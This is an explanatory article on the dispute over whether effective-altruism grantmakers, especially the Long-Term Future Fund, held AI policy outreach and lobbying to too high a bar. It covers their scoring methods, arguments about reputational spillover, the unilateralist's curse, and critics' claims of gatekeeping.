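# Can poor AI policy outreach harm later efforts? The dispute over funders' caution

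## The funds and what they have said about contact with policymakers

Policy outreach is direct contact with lawmakers, officials or their staff to inform or persuade them, including lobbying for a particular law. People who want to do this work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) usually need a grant first, and some apply to funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Some of these funders fear that clumsy advocates could "poison the well" by making such a bad impression on policymakers that later advocates of the same cause get a worse hearing. They therefore hold applicants who plan to approach government to a higher standard than applicants who plan to study it, and they turn some would-be advocates away. Critics answer that the funders overrate the danger and overlook the harm a refusal can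 do, and that a few grantmakers end up deciding who may speak to policymakers.

Much of the dispute concerns the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and its parent, EA Funds. EA Funds started in 2017 inside the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, and became a separate project in 2020. It passes on donations through four funds, which together distributed more than $35 million in 2022. The LTFF made small grants, about $35,000 on average, to people and young projects working on global catastrophic risks, especially from AI and pandemics. Most of the money went to research stipends, doctoral costs and retraining. The EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) pays for work that supports the movement itself, such as university groups, retreats and career advice. The other two funds cover animal welfare and global health.

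A handful of managers decided which projects the LTFF funded. Asya Bergal joined in June 2020, became chair in February 2021, and for part of that time also worked at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, as EA Funds disclosed in 2023. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022. *April 2023*, the fund's payout report for the sixteen months to that date (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists the other permanent managers as Linchuan Zhang, Oliver Habryka and Caleb Parikh, along with five guest managers. Parikh also led EA Funds as a whole. The LTFF's custom was to fund a project if at least one manager was excited about it, and the others needed strong reasons to block it.

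The Long-Term Future Fund's managers have since announced, in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, that they were stepping back. They said they would close the fund because donors had trusted them in particular to spend the money well, so as of 2026 the LTFF's record on policy outreach is close to complete.

### How the LTFF scored applications

In August 2023 Zhang and Parikh, writing for the Long-Term Future Fund, described how the fund assessed applications. One manager led the assessment of each application, weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scored it from -5 to +5. Other managers could score it too. If the average score exceeded the threshold, the fund approved the grant. From March 2022 to March 2023 the fund received 878 applications and funded 263, or 30%, granting about $9.1 million in total.

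The funding threshold was an average score of 2.0 until November 2022 and 2.5 from then until July 2023. It had risen to 2.9 by the time Zhang and Parikh wrote, because applications had increased in number and quality while donations had fallen. An application with an average of 2.3 would have won a grant in October 2022 but not in December.

Zhang and Parikh added that the fund would never pay for a project it expected to do net harm, however much money it had. So the managers might have rejected one project that scored -3 because they feared it would do damage, and another that scored 2.8 because they expected it to do some good but had better uses for the money. They rarely gave rejected applicants feedback, so most applicants couldn't tell why they had been rejected.

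To show donors what extra money would buy, the two managers also blended real applications into fictional ones and sorted them by the size of the budget that would reach them. A few concerned policy or governance:

| Budget over six months | Threshold | Policy or governance example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | above 2.9 | Fellowship for a technology policy consultant advising on a new existential-risk division at a US think tank ($50,000) |
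| $5 million | 2.5 | Two weeks' work by a researcher with legal expertise on antitrust law and AI safety coordination ($2,500) |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | None |
| $10 million | lower than at any time in the fund's history | Master's degree in conflict and security, with a focus on AI and geopolitics ($75,000) |

None of these examples involves trying to persuade a lawmaker. That is weak evidence of a policy against it, because Zhang and Parikh drew the examples at random from recent applications and listed only a few at each level. The published method also uses the same threshold for every project. If the fund held outreach to a higher standard, it must have done so through the marks managers gave or the amount of evidence they wanted before giving a good mark. A mark that already reflects a project's possible harms should not need a stricter threshold as well, because that would count the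 same harms twice.

### Bergal's distinction between research and outreach

Bergal gave the clearest statement of the stance in 2022, in reply to a public critique of the LTFF's approach to policy projects. Bergal distinguished research into what governments should do from projects that interact with policymakers, and confirmed that the bar for the latter was "much higher". The fund regularly paid for research, and Bergal gave the example of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation to which the LTFF awarded $401,537 in April 2022. Bergal could recall three grants in the previous year for projects involving contact with policymakers, two of them to new projects. For comparison, the LTFF made about 250 grants in 2022. One of the three recipients had asked the fund not to report the grant publicly, so outsiders cannot check the full list.

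Many of the rejected projects involved AI policy work, and Bergal thought the field did not yet have good concrete requests to make of policymakers, a reason that had little to do with reputation. None of the rejected projects Bergal could remember had seemed to offer a huge benefit, and each carried some risk from the particular person or plan. Bergal listed four potential harms, but a proposal with a larger likely benefit might have been funded despite them.

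Bergal was also much more likely to fund senior applicants, but thought the critic's suggestion that the fund expected twenty years in policy was too high. New organisations had to meet a higher standard than other projects because they tend to persist even if the fund later decides they are not worth supporting. In borderline cases, Bergal relied heavily on the views of people already working in policy, because Bergal thought a badly run project has "spillover effects" on their projects.

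Bergal was explicit about giving a personal view, described the LTFF as acting more like a collection of managers than a single body, and only suspected that other managers set a similarly high bar. But Bergal acknowledged that this view had had a big influence on past decisions, and as chair, Bergal reviewed grants that other managers had evaluated. The chair's personal view could therefore affect grant decisions much as a formal rule would, even if no one had adopted one.

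### Two grants in the payout report

The 2023 payout report includes two write-ups in which a manager explains a decision to fund policy outreach despite caution about such work. The report has no general rule on policy outreach.

Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on information security at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere, applied for money to start Palisade Research. The organisation would assess the risks of AI systems and explain them to the public, AI companies and government, partly in the hope of building political support for slowing AI down. Parikh approved $98,000. In the write-up, Parikh reported being "generally sceptical" of people who take up policy-related work without first holding lower-stakes positions in similar areas. Ladish overcame this scepticism by taking the possible harms seriously and developing plans with more experienced policy professionals.

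The other grant was unrelated to AI. Solomon Sia wanted to improve the American rules on prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of future events. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates these markets. Zhang's write-up describes a $71,000 stipend for consultation and recommendations, but the table of grants in the same report lists $138,000 for "Support to lobby the CFTC and legalise prediction markets". The report does not explain the difference. Zhang favoured the grant because Sia seemed unusually competent and knew technology regulation well, which Zhang thought was true of very few people in the movement.

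Looking back a year later, Zhang judged that a connection with effective altruism had probably been "a mild plus in 2022, and a moderate liability in 2023". Zhang did not say why, but FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed between the two dates. If that was the cause, the worst damage to the movement's standing with regulators in those years came from FTX's collapse rather than from an inexperienced lobbyist. Sia and a collaborator disagreed with Zhang and thought the connection still helped.

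### The question session of September 2023

The managers took questions from the public that September in an "ask me anything" session, or AMA, on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. Linch, calebp and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, gave individual answers, and these often diverged. ("Linch" is Zhang and "calebp" is Parikh.)

Two participants asked which grants divided the managers most. Zhang's first example was a grant with both high upside and high downside, perhaps because the applicant showed warning signs or wanted to work in a naturally sensitive area. Managers often disagreed about how to weigh the two. Habryka named grants that were "very PR-risky", meaning likely to bring bad publicity, and projects to improve how people reason. Habryka warned that this was partly a guess, because the managers had been too busy to discuss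 many grants with each other. Most applications went to a single manager, whose evaluation the chair then checked. Daniel Eth, a guest manager, saw more disagreement where the path from grant to benefit was indirect, as with certain kinds of governance work, outreach or forecasting. Eth's "outreach" may well include recruiting researchers or addressing the public. None of the three mentioned lobbying, so it is an inference that an application to lobby Congress would fit all three descriptions.

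Zhang came closer to the subject when asked about projects that compete with existing ones. Zhang welcomed competition in general but was more hesitant where a field had room for only one group. Zhang gave the example of a project to persuade California's government, by talking to policymakers, to require companies to report certain AI failures. Zhang thought several groups could not do that at the same time without getting in each other's way.

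A footnote to that answer raised a legal obstacle. EA Funds was then a project of Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in Britain and the United States that received donations on its behalf. As Zhang understood it, the LTFF "may not legally be allowed to regrant to legislative political projects". This was one manager's tentative reading of the law, and it did not cover all policy outreach. The CFTC, for instance, is an agency rather than a legislature, and Sia's grant went ahead under the same host. But if the fund declined to pay for work on a bill, the law could have been the whole reason, so the refusal alone would not be evidence that anyone feared making a bad impression. The arrangement with Effective Ventures was also about to end. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (calebp, Robinson and Howie, 2025) announced that the two would leave Effective Ventures as one organisation, with a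 target date of 1 July 2025.

Greg Colbourn, a participant who favoured a worldwide moratorium on building human-level AI, asked whether the fund would pay for advocacy of one. Lawrence Chan, a new manager then working full time on AI governance, strongly agreed that such work was very important. Chan wanted to fund projects that give safety research more time, and had already done so through another grant programme. The difficulty at the LTFF was that managers did little to seek out applications and could only choose among those that arrived.

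Parikh was "pretty unsure of the sign" of efforts to win a moratorium, meaning whether they would do good or harm on balance. Part of the worry was an overhang, in which computing power might build up during a pause and cause AI to advance suddenly once the pause ended. Parikh thought this view was uncommon among the managers. It differs from Bergal's concern about spillovers because it applies even to skilled advocacy, which could make matters worse by winning the moratorium.

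### Later statements

*EA Infrastructure Fund Ask Us Anything (January 2024)* (Barnes, 2024) introduced the EAIF's own AMA. Someone asked whether the fund had made grants it regretted. Part of the reply was that people generally do worse than they expect in areas where they have little experience, and that very ambitious grantees who are unreliable or unprofessional carry "lots of hidden costs". The reply was about grantees of every kind and did not mention policymakers, and the fund mostly supports the movement's own community. The reply could be used to support caution about lobbying, but it is no evidence of an EAIF policy on lobbying.

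After November 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published another set of fictionalised applications that it had narrowly accepted or rejected. Two of the nine concerned AI governance. In one, an expert in international law asked for $25,000 to finish a book on the law of catastrophic risk, and would also draft model governance structures and advise international bodies directly. In the other, a researcher asked for $40,000 to study how coalitions form in AI governance. So a proposal that included contact with officials could come close to the bar for funding, at least when the applicant was an established scholar and the contact was secondary. No application in the set had lobbying as its main purpose. The managers may have rated such applications far below the bar or far above it, or received hardly any. The set doesn't show which, because it includes only borderline cases.

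EA Funds has launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, led by Lowe Lundin with a full-time team. AI governance is part of its main focus, and it promises funding that is early, fast and "tolerant of failure". That sounds bolder than Bergal's position in 2022, but the two are compatible. A fund can accept losing its grant money on a project that fails without harming anyone else, and still share Bergal's concern about projects that do harm other people. Some of the LTFF's managers plan to keep making grants part-time through two other programmes, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightcone Commons.

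## The case for caution

Bergal's concern about spillovers combines three claims: a clumsy advocate makes a bad impression on a policymaker, the policymaker then thinks less of other people who raise the same cause, and the harm to those people outweighs the benefit of the advocate's project. Any one of these can be false while the others are true. A congressional aide might find one visitor tiresome without holding it against anyone else. Or the aide might become wary of everyone who mentions AI risk, but only for a month, while the visitor's proposal ends up in a bill.

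Hardly anyone disputes that bad meetings leave bad impressions, but people disagree about how far those impressions spread and how much harm they do. *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)* (Akash, 2023) reproduces a Facebook debate between grantmakers and their critics. A commenter below it worried that vague or unachievable campaigns to slow AI down could stir up opposition and "negatively affect later, better efforts". The commenter thought experts were already making good progress on safety standards and on ways to govern computing power. Another commenter asked how much later these better efforts would arrive. The timing matters because clumsy advocacy can do little harm to better efforts if none are coming soon.

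### Four possible harms

weeatquince (2022), in *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, complained that the fund almost never paid for new projects to influence policy. Bergal replied with a list of four ways in which such projects could do damage. A day later another commenter, Ian David Moss, went through the list and argued that funders "tend to overrate the risks of accidental harm". Bergal answered two days after that.

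An advocate might win a policy that turns out to be harmful. Moss thought this was hard to do by accident in Western democracies. Industry lobbyists, think tanks, the media and agency staff all influence a proposal, and it rarely becomes policy without support from many of them. That process weakens good ideas, but it also exposes the movement's proposals to people with different interests, who may notice their flaws. Bergal agreed that this harm was very unlikely for most grants, and added that it tends to accompany unusual success at getting things implemented. But if opposition stops most bad proposals, it will also stop many good ones, which lowers a project's expected benefit as well as its risk.

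Advocates might also make an issue partisan, with one party supporting it and the other opposing it. Moss thought election campaigns were much more likely to do this than ordinary advocacy, and was reassured that Carrick Flynn's 2022 run for Congress had not, in Moss's view, politicised the subject. Bergal again agreed that the harm was very unlikely for most grants, but neither of them tried to estimate the probability. The harm would be serious, because a hostile party would hamper skilled advocates as well as clumsy ones.

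The harm closest to poisoning the well is that policymakers might come to see everyone who cares about the long-term future as off-putting, unrealistic or incompetent. Moss called this easy to avoid, arguing that incompetent advocates get nowhere and do little more than waste the funder's money. Moss also argued that press coverage and famous supporters, including several billionaires, shape policymakers' opinions far more. Bergal was not persuaded, because people who want to talk to policymakers often do get somebody's attention, and that person forms an impression of them "whether or not they make progress" on the policy.

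Bergal has the stronger argument about the person who hears a proposal, since an aide can remember who made it without adopting it. On whether the impression spreads to other advocates, Bergal offered a general opinion and no example. Moss's point about famous supporters became weaker three months later, when FTX collapsed and one of the billionaires became an embarrassment. If that is why Zhang came to see a connection with effective altruism as a liability, then FTX's failure hurt people who had nothing to do with the company. This would support Bergal's view that impressions spread, and Moss's view of where the damaging ones come from.

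A group that makes an excellent impression can still do harm if its presence makes later advocates feel they should work through it. Moss answered that policymakers already hear from a huge number of people, and that a large bureaucracy has far more points of access than one organisation could cover. Bergal did not dispute this, but thought the problem came from other advocates, who assume that someone already has the job or feel awkward about not working with the existing project. Bergal had seen this happen to other projects in the movement, but did not claim to have seen the other three harms first-hand.

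But Bergal also conceded that the problem of taking up the space isn't specific to policy. It is therefore a reason to be strict with all new organisations, as Bergal was, but a poor reason to be stricter with lobbying than with research. In October 2022 Nathan Sherburn, who was considering whether to unite efforts in Australia under a shared vision, asked for concrete examples of the problem, but nobody in the thread gave one.

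### Weak requests and small risks

The possible harms were only half of Bergal's calculation. The other half was the weakness of the projects' requests, which left so little expected benefit that a small risk could decide the matter. Suppose a project has a 5% chance of costing other advocates 100 units of value, which makes an expected loss of 5. If its expected benefit is 50, the risk hardly matters. If its expected benefit is 3, the project does net harm and the fund would refuse it. (These numbers are invented. Bergal thought it would be nice to quantify the risks of every application, but the managers had too little time.)

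Bergal cited an essay by Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, as evidence that AI policy requests were weak. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field and found very little consensus on which would do more good than harm. They did not even agree on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. When experts can't tell whether a law would help, getting it passed may make things worse.

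weeatquince, who had worked on policy in Britain for two years, saw no such shortage. A database of proposals for reducing existential risk had more than 250 entries, and some requests on AI seemed safe to make, for instance that governments be careful about military uses. Yet weeatquince also thought that British AI policy had very little chance of reducing the risk of catastrophe at that time. So the two of them agreed more about the benefits than their argument suggests. They may not even have had the same projects in mind. Bergal said that many of the rejected projects concerned AI, whereas none of the applications weeatquince knew about had focused on it. Zhang, commenting in the same thread, thought people were much less confused about biosecurity policy than about AI policy, and Habryka agreed. Weak requests were therefore a reason for caution about AI projects in 2022, and a much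 weaker one for caution about policy outreach on other risks.

The premise was also becoming outdated. For Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, researchers wrote to 229 people in October and November 2022 and asked how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 possible goals. The researchers received 107 responses and still regarded a lack of strategic clarity as a key bottleneck. The following April, Muehlhauser (2023) wrote in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* that "much has changed" and listed a dozen policies that would probably reduce the risk, including licences for developing the most advanced models, safety tests with an independent auditor, and compulsory reporting of certain incidents. Muehlhauser knew of none that anyone had worked out in enough detail to implement immediately, and warned that any of them might prove harmful on closer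 study.

That was eight months after Bergal's comment. Advocates could now bring to a meeting specific requests that a leading grantmaker tentatively favoured. A funder who still kept its standards just as high had to justify them more by the fear of harm.

### Habryka's doubts about policy work

Oliver Habryka described himself as probably the LTFF manager most sceptical of policy work, mostly for reasons unrelated to harming later advocates' efforts. He had seen several attempts to do policy analysis inside government, or to get cleverer people into it, fail. Many people in policy had said in interviews that they found it very hard to think clearly once they worked in the field. Habryka also considered it somewhat uncooperative for a movement to place its people in government, and thought that trying to do so damaged the movement's reasoning. He saw hardly any policy successes for the long-term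 future.

Other commenters questioned that last point. Kirsten gave the example of reducing lead in the atmosphere, which harms intelligence and health. Habryka agreed that this was a candidate for a great policy and would probably have been excited to fund something of that size, but noted that the people who achieved it hadn't entered politics with the long-term future in mind. weeatquince pointed to the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, a group in the British Parliament that the LTFF had supported, and estimated that it brought about one policy change for every nine months and £35,000 spent. weeatquince admitted to being biased, and a count of policy changes doesn't measure how much safer they made anyone. Zhang objected that most plans for improving the long-term future will fail, including plans for AI safety research. Habryka accepted that both fields had this problem,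 but still expected an additional bad policy project to do more harm than an additional bad piece of safety research.

These doubts probably had little direct effect on the LTFF's decisions. Bergal, who assigned the applications, said that Habryka had been the lead evaluator for almost none of the policy grants. Habryka also said that nearly all policy applicants asked the LTFF not to publish a write-up, and that the managers often referred the good ones to private funders. The published grants therefore understate how much outreach the managers were willing to help.

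### Other people's stake in a grant

If impressions spread, people other than the applicant and the funder also have something to lose. A policy worker who has spent three years getting to know a committee's staff may have to repair the damage after a stranger's bad meeting, and the stranger's budget won't account for that work. That is why Bergal, who consulted others in policy, called them "genuine stakeholders in these decisions". They also knew things about the field that Bergal didn't. But Bergal was surprised by how much they disagreed about which projects were good, so the choice of adviser could greatly affect the result.

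One funder's refusal can carry the same kind of information to another funder. In August 2023 Zhang warned new donors about adverse selection, the tendency of the projects still looking for money to be worse than they appear, because other funders have already examined and refused some of them. Zhang gave anonymised examples:

- An academic proposed a promising line of research as new. A scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang that it was a common one.
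- Another grantmaker had turned down an applicant over serious doubts about the project leader's professional competence. The project was in a sensitive field.
- A colleague had heard rumours about an applicant. Zhang investigated and found enough problems of character or integrity to refuse. Plagiarism and faked data are the sort of thing Zhang had in mind.
- Some donors had paid for projects because they were sure the LTFF would do so and they could act faster. In several cases the LTFF had already said no.

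Funders often can't publish such findings without betraying a confidence or humiliating the applicant, so a newcomer who reads only the application will miss them. Zhang also gave an example of how too much caution can be harmful, or even do more harm than good. Some minor warning signs in an applicant's history had prompted Zhang to look further, but another grantmaker funded the project first, apparently without the same checks. Zhang followed up later and was reasonably sure that none of the worries had come true.

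A refusal alone is weak evidence that a project is harmful, since most rejected projects were simply not worth their cost, and none of Zhang's examples mentions lobbying. Even the funder may not know whether a project would do harm. A commenter on *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)* explained that grantmakers stop evaluating an application once it is clearly below the bar, often long before concluding that the project would do damage. It's also much easier to be confident that a quarter of all applications are harmful than to say which ones. A new funder therefore learns far more by asking why a project was rejected than by copying the decision.

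### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five funders independently assess a harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that all five refuse is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is about a 41% chance that at least one funds it and the project goes ahead.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the problem and gave a general formula for it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If each of *N* parties has a probability *p* of misjudging a harmful project as good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The parties in the model are unselfish and unbiased. Each estimates the project's value with a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The most optimistic party therefore decides for everyone. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the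 bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

Claire Zabel, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, used this argument in the Facebook debate. Kat Woods of Nonlinear, an organisation that supports AI safety projects, had announced a network in which more than 50 funders could review an application, and encouraged rejected applicants to keep trying. Zabel replied that a harmful project that applies to enough funders will eventually get funded, and that a "substantial fraction" of rejected applications seemed harmful in expectation, though far from all. With 50 independent funders and the same 10% error rate, the formula gives a 99.5% chance that at least one would approve a harmful project. The risk in a real network would be lower, because the funders would not all read every application. Woods also planned to let them discuss applicants, so that anyone who feared harm could warn the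 others.

Discussion matters because the formula assumes that funders err independently. If all five funders in the first example rely on the same adviser and always make the same mistake, the chance that at least one errs falls from 41% back to 10%. Funders in this field are somewhere between these two cases, as the LTFF's ties to Open Philanthropy illustrate.

Bostrom and colleagues proposed several remedies, including sharing information and voting. If three of the five funders had to agree, the chance of paying for the harmful project would drop from 41% to about 0.9%. If the parties can't communicate, each can require a higher estimated value before acting. In one version of the model, each of two parties should act only if its own estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. This is a formal argument for requiring a higher estimated value when a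 project might do harm and any of several funders could pay for it.

The remedies also stop good projects. Suppose each of five funders has a 60% chance of recognising a good project. It will be funded 99% of the time if any one funder can approve it, but 68% of the time if three must agree. The 41% figure applies only to harmful projects. A funder can't use the formula to estimate how common those are among applications for funding to meet policymakers, which is what Bergal and Moss disagreed about.

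Bostrom and colleagues considered the objection that people who defied their peers have often done good, as Daniel Ellsberg arguably did by leaking the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They suspected that such successes are easier to remember than the failures. But they accepted that if a group is already biased against acting alone, more deference will make the bias worse. If Moss was right that funders overrate accidental harm, the movement's grantmakers already had this bias.

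## The case that caution has become gatekeeping

weeatquince had some reason to think the movement's funders were already biased against action. His post of August 2022 mentioned five applicants who had seemed competent to him and whom the LTFF had rejected: someone at an established think tank, three groups that wanted to start think tanks of their own, and a group planning a mass campaign. He had come across them without looking, and assumed there were many more. None of the five had focused on AI, so weak AI requests can't explain these refusals.

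Applicants had also told weeatquince what they heard from the fund. In his paraphrase, the managers saw a high risk of harm but could not say what it was, or they wanted to fund the project but someone anonymous had vetoed it. Another worry was that a project might succeed and then be hard to shut down if the fund came to dislike it. These accounts are second-hand, and weeatquince called his evidence circumstantial. He was also an applicant, and the fund had paid for his policy work in 2019.

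Bergal confirmed the part about anonymity. Sometimes a person had told the fund's managers something that made a project look riskier or less useful, and they had withheld both the information and its source from the applicant to protect the source's privacy. That is a decent reason, since few people would speak frankly otherwise. But applicants who don't know what someone has said about them can't correct a mistake or fix a real fault.

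In one complaint, weeatquince described an interview in which a manager spent an hour asking why anyone should do policy work at all. The manager, Habryka, called this a caricature and said he often asked people doing technical AI safety research the same sort of question. weeatquince then edited the post to say that this might not be an issue.

His complaint about advertising is stronger. The fund's website invited applications for "policy analysis, advocacy", and an EA Funds employee wrote in December 2021 that the fund would be excited to consider grants related to policy and politics. Habryka pointed out that the website did not list policy advocacy by name, but few applicants would notice the distinction. Some people therefore applied without knowing how high the bar was. weeatquince wanted the fund to explain the bar on its website, and advised policy applicants to try other funders,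 such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

### Vetoes by outside experts

weeatquince also worried about what happens when a manager who knows little about policy asks several experts for their views and lets any of them block a grant. If the experts object to different things, hardly any project will satisfy them all. This is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic judge decides.

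Suppose each expert wrongly objects to a good project 20% of the time, and the experts err independently. If any expert can veto a project, a good one gets past five experts about 33% of the time (0.8⁵) and past two experts 64% of the time.

Habryka first replied that the fund's managers rarely blocked one another's grants. When weeatquince explained that he meant outsiders, Habryka said the fund seldom asked more than one or two experts and that he would be surprised if the effect were large. But he added that the fund probably wouldn't pay for a policy project if the expert it asked was negative about it. On reflection, he thought the fund might consult more experts about policy than about other subjects.

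Vetoes stop harmful projects too. If each expert also wrongly approves a harmful project 20% of the time, the results are:

| Experts with a veto | Good projects that survive | Harmful projects that survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 64% | 4% |
| 3 | 51% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.03% |

A second expert stops another 16% of the good projects and another 16% of the harmful ones. A third stops another 13% of the good projects but only 3% of the harmful ones. The third veto is therefore worthwhile only if the harmful projects in the pool would do at least about four times as much harm as the good ones would do good. On these invented numbers, Habryka's figure of one or two experts is about right.

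The real error rate might be higher than 20%, though. The fund's advisers stood to lose from a newcomer's bad meeting and would get little credit for a good one, so even honest advisers had a reason to object too often. One commenter thought the advisers' influence called for more transparency, and suggested asking them how they would feel if the fund named them.

### What a refusal costs

Moss, who knew something about how at least three of the movement's grantmakers worked, said they almost never assessed the risks of not acting. If an advocate doesn't speak to a policymaker tomorrow, someone else will, and the funder may want the policymaker to ignore that person's advice.

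weeatquince listed other costs. A refusal can make a project miss a moment when governments are unusually willing to listen, as they were about pandemics during COVID, though he didn't name a project that had missed its chance. Money can also make a project safer, for instance by paying for a good communications specialist. Some projects exist partly to reduce the risk of bad impressions. He knew of one that helped academics talk to policymakers and believed it had made such contact safer.

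Funders and applicants disagreed about who posed a risk. As weeatquince understood it, funders felt safest with very senior people they knew well. Policy workers told him that senior people often bring political baggage, while junior people can work without attracting attention.

He also feared that a higher bar for action than for research would lead the movement to study problems forever and drive away people who wanted to do something about them. He called this speculation, and it is hard to test because there is no record of the people who never applied.

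A refusal may not stop the project. One of the five applicants got money from FTX. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied Congress for AI safety laws, started in 2023 with money from private donors and a programme called Lightspeed Grants, and was already at work when the LTFF rejected its application in March 2024. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project has a 5% chance of doing harm with proper funding and a 10% chance if it has to manage on very little. If half of the rejected projects go ahead anyway, refusing them leaves the overall risk of harm at 5% and loses at least half of the benefit. But refusals do stop projects when enough funders agree, and CAIP closed in 2025 for lack of money.

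### Three researchers for every advocate

That year two former members of CAIP's staff tried to quantify the funders' caution. Jason Green-Lowe, the executive director, argued in a series of seven posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, that American work on AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate and needed more advocates than researchers.

Green-Lowe went through organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles, sorted staff by job title, and divided managers and support staff according to what their organisations did. The count, which left out technical researchers and government employees, came to the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 to one. Green-Lowe didn't publish the list, because some organisations prefer to keep a low profile, but offered to consider showing it to people with specific objections.

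Green-Lowe thought the true ratio was probably higher, since the count excluded British institutes whose research also applies to the United States. But it also excluded CAIP's own ten staff, who were likely to need other jobs soon, and counting all of them as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1 to one. To account for researchers who also talk to officials, Green-Lowe assumed that researchers spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and were half as effective at it. Research still outweighed advocacy by about 2.8 to one.

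A ratio alone can't show that anything is wrong, so Green-Lowe compared researchers to surveyors on a building site. A surveyor who lays out plots for a thousand builders makes them all more productive, but one with only a single builder to assist would do better to help build. Likewise, research on AI policy is only worth much if there are enough advocates to use it.

The comparison assumes that there is already something worth building. Bergal had doubted this in 2022. Green-Lowe thought the basic research was largely complete, and listed eleven policies that researchers had proposed but nobody had drafted in detail. Muehlhauser had noticed much the same gap in 2023. Bergal saw the lack of good policy requests as a reason to hold back on outreach. Green-Lowe saw the lack of detailed ones as evidence that funders had paid too few people to turn ideas into bills. But people can draft bills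 without meeting congressional aides, so a funder who feared bad impressions could have paid for the drafting and put off the meetings.

The second former employee roughly estimated that less than 3% of all AI safety funding went to advocacy. Less than 2% of the grants that funders had published went directly to advocacy, but the writer raised the estimate because funders often keep political grants private. The writer was 90% confident that the true share was between 1% and 15%. Someone familiar with the funding suggested 2.5%, or about $20 million of perhaps $800 million a year.

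That total includes technical research, so a low percentage doesn't mean funders preferred governance research to advocacy. The estimate also focused on groups that American tax law classes as 501(c)(4) organisations, which mainly do advocacy. Donors can't claim a tax deduction for gifts to these groups, and many foundations can't support them at all, so part of the shortfall would exist even if no funder worried about reputations.

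Both writers had an interest in the conclusion. Green-Lowe's series began with an appeal for donations to CAIP, and the colleague, writing after CAIP had closed, urged readers to give to other advocacy groups. But the colleague conceded that CAIP's own mistakes had probably contributed more to its closure than the colleague first believed, and that few funders seemed to oppose advocacy altogether. The colleague also accepted that the risk of entrenching a bad policy or making AI a partisan issue justified a higher bar, though not one as high as funders had set.

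Open Philanthropy gave a different explanation for the shortage when it declined to support CAIP. It said it had an especially high bar for 501(c)(4) groups because their sensitivity and tax treatment made donors scarce. Some months earlier, Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, had said that AI policy work on the political right was short of good projects. He said millions of dollars were available, perhaps tens of millions, but years of searching had found only a few projects that met the bar. A critic replied that Open Philanthropy's past choices had kept it from meeting most of the people who could do such work.

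tlevin, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, wrote that small and medium-sized donors could be very helpful for some kinds of policy advocacy. The foundation and other funders couldn't pay for everything good, or couldn't pay quickly enough. This supports the critics' claim that worthwhile advocacy was going without money, although limits on what a foundation can fund would produce the same result as excessive caution.

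### The grantmakers' own backgrounds

In 2022 Jordan Schneider, commenting on weeatquince's post, suggested that funders hire more managers with policy experience. Zhang answered that such people were hard to find, because they would also need good judgement and need to be more useful at the fund than in their present jobs. Schneider added that someone who understood Congress might still be a poor judge of a project aimed at a federal agency or another country.

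Green-Lowe returned to the idea in 2025, using LinkedIn profiles and staff biographies to count the political advocacy experts and researchers among the people who evaluated AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, the LTFF, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and two smaller funders. A political advocacy expert needed several years of full-time work in politics or government, some of it spent persuading others to adopt a position. Only one person clearly qualified. Green-Lowe counted five borderline cases as half an expert each and ten people with slight experience as 15% each, for a total of 5. The same method gave 19 researchers, or 3.8 for every political expert.

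The result depends heavily on the five borderline cases, some of which seem to have been unfilled posts at a funder. Counting all five as political experts lowers the ratio to 2.2, and counting them all as researchers raises it to 8.6. Researchers are in the majority either way. Green-Lowe inferred that these researchers preferred to fund people like themselves, but the census can't show this. A movement that attracts many researchers would end up with researchers both applying for and awarding its grants, even if nobody was biased.

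Green-Lowe sent drafts to the five funders and received factual corrections, but no answer that seemed satisfactory. Funders do consult outside political experts, but Green-Lowe thought that many of them were too junior and that a grantmaker could ignore them without consequence. Habryka's explanation was that very few qualified people want to be full-time grantmakers, and that a part-timer takes just as long to assess but does much less work. An Open Philanthropy employee had already written that the foundation was keen on advocacy but had taken a while to find staff who could judge it. This fits Green-Lowe's diagnosis, though it suggests the foundation was slow rather than hostile.

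Green-Lowe, who had spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services, also wanted funders to publish a scoring system. In those competitions, a programme might get up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised. When Green-Lowe asked whether the LTFF had formal written criteria, one of its managers replied that no functional fund anywhere had them. Green-Lowe's experience shows that this was wrong. Another manager had once suggested comparing projects by the number of "micro-dooms" they prevented, each a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, but later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right.

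Influence is much harder to count than apartments, and grantees scored on the number of meetings they hold will hold a lot of them. Green-Lowe proposed scoring the quality of the meetings as well, and letting funders overrule the total score if they explained why. Funders couldn't use a scoring system to determine how likely a clumsy advocate is to harm others, but they would have to write down how much that fear had affected their decision. Rejected policy applicants had been unable to find this out.

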